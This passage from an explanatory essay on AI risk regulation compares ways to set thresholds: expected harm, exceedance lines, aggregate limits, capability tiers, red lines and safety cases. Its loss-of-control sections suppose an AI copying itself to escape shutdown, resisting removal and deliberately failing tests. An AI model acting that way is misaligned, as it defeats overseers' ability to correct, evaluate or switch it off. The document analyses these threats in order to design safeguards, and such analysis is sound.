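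| Study it for a year, then launch only if it is safe | 0.8 × 90 | 72 |
| Launch now, and people can switch it off after a year | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 | 74 |

Launching now has an expected gain of 20 over never launching, so an analyst who compared only those two options would approve. Waiting is worth 52 more than launching now. If people can switch the system off, launching now is slightly better than waiting, even though the harm in any one year is just as bad. A working off switch is therefore worth 54 to someone who has to launch today, and we can tell that it is worth a lot without knowing the value of civilisation.

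The argument depends on people learning something while they wait. If a year of study reveals nothing, launching a year later gives 18, which is worse than 20. This is a serious limitation for AI, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a system has real power. Waiting can also cause permanent losses. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, and if superintelligence could have saved some of them, a delay is irreversible for them too. He often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so that the wait comes when people have an actual system to study. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when its harms are irreversible.

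### Permanent disempowerment with few deaths

A loss of control could also be terrible because it is irreversible, even if hardly anybody died. Suppose AI systems permanently ran the world and made every human life a tenth less good than it would have been otherwise. With a constant population of 8 billion, the loss in each generation would equal 800 million whole lives. After ten generations, the total loss would equal the lives of everyone on Earth today, with no deaths to enter in a severity table. Discounting would shrink that total, as it does for lost output.

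An assessor can call such an event a catastrophe without waiting ten generations. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by how much it lowers the *expected* value of the future. If a takeover has a 90% chance of being permanent and would then destroy half of the future's value, it lowers the expected value by at least 45% on the day it happens. Both inputs are guesses, but assessors can debate them at the time.

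Some people would deny that permanent AI rule must be bad. Greaves points out that humans being replaced by other intelligent, sentient beings who lived well need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. By the same reasoning, a future in which people were comfortable but powerless might be good. The option-value argument for keeping control is that people could be wrong about this. If they kept control, they could still hand it over later if they decided AI rule was better, but they could not take it back if they lost it and came to regret it.

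Standard economic models do not account for people surviving but losing control over their future. In Jones's models, the only disaster is that everyone dies, so a world in which people grew richer, lived to 200 and never again made an important decision would count as a success.

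## Ways to set AI thresholds without a maximum severity

Regulators and AI companies have to decide which systems may run, even if people can't agree on how severe extinction or permanent disempowerment would be. They can limit the probability of a disaster, its expected harm or a combination of the two, or they can use rules that don't depend on either number. A comparison of two hypothetical AI systems shows how much the choice matters.

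System A has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. System B has a 0.001% chance each year, or 1 in 100,000, of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Neither can cause any other harm. In the table, the limit on risk to one person and the exceedance limit come from British safety rules. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | Limit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
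| Probability at a harm floor | 0.1% a year for more than 50 deaths | Fails (1%) | Passes (0.001%) |
| Expected harm | 100 deaths a year | Passes (10) | Fails (80,000) |
| Risk to any one person | 1 in 10,000 a year | Passes (1 in 800 million) | Passes (1 in 100,000) |
| Exceedance limit | 0.01/N a year for N or more deaths | Fails (1,000 times over) | Fails (8 million times over) |
| Value at risk | 50 deaths, ignoring the worst 0.1% of years | Fails (1,000) | Passes (0) |
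| Expected shortfall | An average of 100,000 deaths in the worst 0.1% of years | Passes (1,000) | Fails (80 million) |
| Probability of an irreversible outcome | 1 in a million a year | Passes (0) | Fails (10 in a million) |
| Guarantee | Extinction must be impossible | Passes | Fails |
| Capability threshold | A set level of ability | Depends on what A can do | Depends on what B can do |

### Limits on probability, expected deaths and personal risk

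The limit on events above 50 deaths uses the same number as California's law. It is fairly practical, because developers can ignore how far beyond 50 deaths the losses might go. But it makes B look safer than A, although B has 8,000 times as many expected deaths. B would fail only if the limit were below 0.001%, and then a system with a 1-in-50,000 chance of killing 60 people would fail too, so no single probability limit suits both kinds of accident.

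A limit of 100 expected deaths a year puts the two systems in a more sensible order, but the chance of extinction it allows depends on the ceiling. If only living people count, the limit allows a 1-in-80-million chance each year. If extinction counts as 8 trillion deaths because it prevents future lives, the limit allows 1 in 80 billion. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction each year would pass under the first ceiling, with 8 expected deaths a year, and fail under the second, with 8,000.

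B fails either way, so the disagreement about future people doesn't affect the decision about B. A regulator could run the calculation with several ceilings and look more closely only when the results conflict. This resembles robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the possible tools for AI but describes such techniques as largely untested there.

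Many safety regulators also limit the risk to each individual. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives upper limits for the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. B passes because it exposes everyone on Earth to a risk of 1 in 100,000. A also passes if its accident could happen to anyone, but fails if the same 1,000 people are always in danger. A limit on personal risk protects people from bearing an unfair share of the danger, but it ignores how many could die together, so regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people.

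### Exceedance limits

HSE regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. That is one point on a graph of frequency against deaths. An exceedance limit extends that point to a line, which sets a maximum frequency for every size of accident.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, advised inspectors of sites with dangerous chemicals. It assumed that the line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, meaning that an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is

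$$F(N) = \frac{0.01}{N}$$

where $F(N)$ is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill $N$ or more people. At 1,000 deaths the line allows 1 in 100,000, and A's chance is 1 in 100. B is below the line for smaller numbers of deaths and crosses it at 1,000. At 8 billion deaths the line allows only 1 in 800 billion.

To compare a system with the line, an assessor has to estimate the chance of exceeding each number of deaths but doesn't have to name the largest possible number. The ceiling still affects how much total harm the line allows. For a system that is exactly on the line everywhere, the expected deaths equal the area under it, and each tenfold range of $N$ adds the same amount:

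$$\int_{N}^{10N} \frac{0.01}{x}\,dx = 0.01 \ln 10 \approx 0.023$$

With a ceiling of $H$ deaths, the total is

$$E = 0.01\,(1 + \ln H)$$

This is the Pareto law with a tail index of 1, so the total grows without limit as $H$ rises, but very slowly. Raising the assumed worst case a thousandfold, from 8 billion to 8 trillion, increases the total by less than a third, from 0.24 to 0.31 deaths a year.

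A line with a slope of −2 through the same point is $F(N) = 0.5/N^2$. The range from 50 to 500 deaths adds 0.009 expected deaths a year, the range from 500 to 5,000 adds 0.0009, and the total converges without any ceiling on the number of deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the Dutch limit for nuclear accidents has this slope. It allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the limit would require a yearly probability below 1 in $6 \times 10^{22}$, which nobody could ever demonstrate.

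Each slope implies a judgement about how much to avoid large accidents. With a slope of −1, society accepts as many expected deaths from accidents that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people as from accidents that kill between 10 and 100. With a slope of −2, it accepts far fewer from the larger accidents. HSE's guidance to inspectors says that research had questioned building extra aversion to large accidents into a formula, and that HSE had come to prefer plain expected deaths. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than 8 billion separate deaths might want a steeper line, but a steeper line through the same point would also tighten the limit for accidents that kill 500.

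The height of the line is just as open to dispute. Extending a rule about chemical plants from 50 deaths to 8 billion is an enormous extrapolation. Regulators disagree even at 1,000 deaths, for which the acceptable frequency ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year in a 2020 Sandia National Laboratories survey cited by Koessler and colleagues. They also point out that larger benefits can justify a higher limit, and AI might well bring larger benefits than a chlorine store. Making the line 1,000 times higher would change the result for A, which would just pass, but B would still be 8,000 times over.

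Even for chemicals, the criterion has not been a strict ban. HSE once estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it, and said in its guidance to inspectors that it did not enforce risk reductions on this ground alone. Operators must make risks that are tolerable but not trivial "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance values a prevented death at £1.65 million and mentions a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefit. By that standard, the owner of a system exactly on the line at 8 billion deaths would have to spend at most £165,000 a year to remove its risk of extinction. This figure depends on expected deaths, so the lack of a known maximum severity is a problem again once a system is below the limit.

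### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks also use value at risk and expected shortfall to describe large losses. If a bank's investments have a one-day value at risk of $1 million at the 95% level, there is a 95% chance that they will lose no more than $1 million in a day. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining 5% of cases. Touzet and colleagues consider expected shortfall a much better measure of extreme risk, because value at risk doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off.

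B's value at risk is zero if the cut-off excludes the worst 0.1% of years, because its chance of causing any deaths is only 0.001%. It would still be zero if B could kill 8 trillion people. Limiting value at risk to 50 deaths at this level is the same as limiting the chance of more than 50 deaths to 0.1%.

Expected shortfall does include B's catastrophe. The catastrophe occurs in one of every hundred of the worst 0.1% of years, so deaths in those years average 80 million for B, compared with 1,000 for A.

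With a heavy tail, however, expected shortfall is no easier to calculate than expected harm. Under a Pareto law it is a fixed multiple of value at risk:

$$\text{expected shortfall} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1} \times \text{value at risk}$$

The multiple is 3 when the tail index $\alpha$ is 1.5 and 11 when it is 1.1. When $\alpha$ is 1 or below, the expected shortfall is infinite because the mean is infinite. A ceiling on severity makes the expected shortfall finite, but its value then depends largely on the ceiling. For example, if disasters kill at least 1,000 people each and have a tail index of 0.5, the worst 1% each kill more than 10 million, whether the ceiling is 80 million or 8 billion. But the average for that worst 1% is 47 million deaths with the lower ceiling and 556 million with the higher one.

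A regulator could respond by limiting value at risk at several levels, for example at 99%, 99.99% and 99.9999%. Each level gives a point on the exceedance curve, so this is equivalent to an exceedance limit. Bank regulators address the problem differently, by also requiring stress tests, in which a bank must show that it would survive a fixed, severe scenario such as a deep recession. But the scenarios also have to be plausible, so this method could leave out the same extremes that the UK leaves out of its National Risk Register.

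### A separate limit for irreversible outcomes

The rules so far all require measuring the harm. A regulator could instead limit the probability of a whole class of irreversible outcomes, such as extinction and permanent loss of control, without rating how bad each one is.

A passes a limit of one in a million a year because the world recovers from its accident, although the harm is permanent for the people it kills. B is ten times over the limit. A regulator who also applied the 0.1% limit on events above 50 deaths would reject both systems, A because its accidents are too frequent and B because its accident is permanent.

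An extinction limit of one in a million a year is less strict than it sounds. A system exactly at that limit has 8,000 expected deaths a year among living people, 80 times the table's limit on expected deaths. It is also 800,000 times over the exceedance line. Koessler and colleagues note that many regulators use one in a million a year as the limit for a single person's risk of death. That risk is tiny compared with the other dangers in a person's life, but that doesn't make the same number acceptable for humanity.

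The class is still a kind of top level, but this matters little as long as every outcome in it calls for the same response, which is to keep the system switched off until the probability is low enough. It would matter more if a company had to choose between a small chance of extinction and a larger chance of disempowerment.

### Why the limit has to cover all systems over time

Suppose regulators allow each new AI release a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 releases is

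$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

A hundred systems like B running for a century would create the same risk. If the systems share weaknesses, the total could be lower, but it can't exceed 10%, the sum of the separate risks. Humanity has only one chance to avoid an irreversible outcome, so the total risk is what counts. If a total risk of one in a million a year is divided equally among 100 systems, each is allowed one in 100 million a year.

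Other industries already adjust their limits in this way. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to the sum of the three. The unit of time also matters. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, but if airlines fly 100 million hours a year, that still allows one such failure every ten years.

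AI developers often judge a model by its *marginal* risk, meaning how much riskier it is than something already available, such as an internet search or a rival's model. This is reasonable for a single decision but dangerous over many, because small increases compound. If each release is 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after fifty increases is 117 times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the overall risk rises without anyone detecting it. Koessler and colleagues add that each company could justify reckless behaviour by pointing out that its competitors will be reckless too.

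Somebody has to divide a total limit among companies. No international body has the authority to do that, and a new company could find that older ones had used up the whole allowance. In *Risk Tiers* (2025), Caputo, Campos and colleagues observe that most discussion concerns individual companies, whereas society accepts the risk from all of them together. They recommend standard methods that would let governments add up the contributions. Even a rough national total would show when a series of individually acceptable decisions had become unacceptable.

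Adding up different kinds of risk is harder. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries called "globally at least equivalent", under which a higher risk in one place can be acceptable if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. That works for road and factory deaths, but it would be hard to defend for extinction, since preventing ordinary accidents does nothing for the people who would have lived later if extinction had not occurred. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model, but a separate limit for irreversible outcomes implies that it should.

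### Showing that a tiny probability is small enough

Testing alone cannot prove that a system meets a limit of one catastrophe per million years. To be 95% confident, an assessor would need about three million years of operation without one. Running a million copies for three years wouldn't be enough, because copies of the same model are likely to share the same faults.

Assessors can build up an estimate from smaller steps, but they also have to consider the chance that the whole model is wrong. Suppose a careful analysis puts the yearly risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and that the true risk is 1%. The possible mistake then accounts for almost all of the overall risk, which is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the limit.

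A firm limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that nobody can easily adjust the final answer. Regulators can also require a safety margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers compare the upper end of the uncertainty range, rather than the average, with the limit. A system with a best estimate of 0.5 in a million and an upper end of 20 in a million would then fail.

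These methods produce a less misleading number, but it may still be too imprecise to base a decision on. A limit can still be useful then if the burden of proof is on the developer, who would have to explain why a system should run when nobody can show that its risk is acceptable. However, many harmless systems might also fail to meet that burden.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

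In 2024, when companies were beginning to publish capability thresholds, Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which companies would set a risk threshold stating how much risk is acceptable, use it to decide which capabilities call for stronger safeguards, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The risk threshold would inform those decisions without determining them until risk estimates became more reliable.

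Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If ten groups are likely to try each year, a model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.01 percentage points. Experts would then judge which test results correspond to that much help, and those results would become the capability threshold. If intelligence agencies later learned that 100 groups were trying, the threshold would have to be stricter, even though the model had not changed.

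This gives a reason for the threshold that outsiders can check, and it prevents a company from deciding what risk is acceptable only after seeing the results. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict. They argued that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the acceptable level of risk. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

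The method works best for misuse, where analysts can count attackers and estimate how much help they get. For loss of control, there is no established way to convert a test result into a probability, and a deceptive system might deliberately do badly on the test. A company that followed all the steps could still end up choosing its capability threshold by instinct.

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. They recommend acting when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw the model after release. They also advise against counting some safeguards when assessing a model, because users can often bypass or remove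 them.

Early thresholds make sense when a mistake would be permanent, but two evaluators could easily disagree about whether one has been crossed. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" as more than detectable, which leaves a wide range of possible readings, and "halfway to expert" makes sense only if ability has equal steps. Evaluators can at least tell from the wording which way to lean when the evidence is unclear, and developers could reduce disagreement by agreeing on specific tests for each capability.

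### Tiers that change method when the numbers fail

In a report on an expert meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo and colleagues propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm. Developers would choose the safeguards for each tier in advance. In one illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm are not.

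When severity is too hard to estimate, as it may be for loss of control, one proposal is to define tiers by scenarios instead of numbers. The top tier would be the full version of a harmful scenario, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. If scenarios don't work either, capabilities would define the tiers.

Scenario tiers for loss of control might begin with an AI system that copies itself to a rented server before its developer shuts it down. A higher tier could involve a system that resists removal for weeks, and the top tier a system that people can never remove. This avoids putting a number on the harm in the top tier. But it assumes that milder incidents come first, and a capable system that hid its intentions might give no such warning. Capability tests could provide an earlier signal, so using them alongside the scenarios from the start would be safer than adding them only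 after the scenarios had failed.

Safety buffers are the other useful part of the proposal. Caputo and colleagues want larger margins for error in the higher tiers and where measurements are less certain. A borderline system would then go into the higher of the two tiers. They also conclude that an extremely capable system may be unacceptable whatever safeguards its developer adds, if attackers can remove them.

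### Red lines

A red line forbids an outcome or a capability regardless of the benefits. British regulators accept this principle for some hazards. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". Raman and colleagues likewise see no benefit that could justify what they call intolerable risks.

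Taken literally, a ban on any probability of extinction would rule out a great deal, since almost any powerful technology could conceivably cause extinction. A red line is more workable if it forbids something people can observe. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model that can copy itself, and say the threshold should be set several levels earlier to leave a margin of safety. In their table of recommendations, however, they set the threshold at self-replication itself, which leaves no margin.

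Red lines on capabilities can also forbid the wrong thing. A system that can copy itself may have no motive or opportunity to do so, and a system without that ability might still cause a catastrophe by giving bad advice to a government. A few red lines are still worth having, because a clear rule is harder to argue away under commercial pressure than a probability that a company estimates for itself. But they cover only the dangers that someone has thought of.

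### Safety cases

Developers can also make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this model will not escape human control", into smaller claims that people can examine. Anthropic's requirement for a "strong argument" is a similar idea.

Small doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is only about 82%. Limiting the total chance of error to one in a million would require each claim to have at most a 1-in-20-million chance of being false. Touzet and colleagues also note that in safety cases, people often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can. For example, they may test whether a model behaves well in a laboratory instead of whether it behaves well when it has real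 power.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a further objection to safety cases from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people trying to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it is not. She proposes that they try to show it is unsafe instead. An independent team with that task would make a safety case more convincing, although it could not find every unknown danger. Ziosi and colleagues therefore leave open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, and they warn that such cases could create a false sense of safety.

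### Guarantees for unacceptable events

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with fixed tests that a system either passes or fails. The designers of a nuclear reactor have to show that it can protect its core after a major pipe breaks, even if the worst single failure in a safety system happens at the same time. An aircraft has to be able to climb after losing an engine at the most critical point of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't use probability estimates for certification because it accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify.

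Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove that it is. Such a rule would not require a maximum severity or an estimate of how bad the harm is. B would fail because its chance of causing extinction is above zero.

But Touzet and colleagues also explain why nobody can apply the rule to advanced AI today. No list of test accidents could cover everything a general-purpose AI system might do, and the system may find ways around the rules that are supposed to contain it. Developers also cannot safely stage a real loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems with mathematically provable safety and better methods for understanding how existing models work.

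The other industries do not achieve zero risk. A reactor that passes its tests can withstand the accidents in those tests, but Fukushima's reactors failed after a tsunami larger than their designers had planned for. A proof about an AI system would likewise depend on assumptions about computers, networks and people.

A more modest guarantee might still be valuable. Engineers could try to prove that a piece of software blocks every command from an AI system to a power station. That guarantee would hold however capable the AI became, as long as it had no other route to the station and no operator opened one. No proof about software could rule out passive loss of control, because in that case people themselves hand over the decisions.
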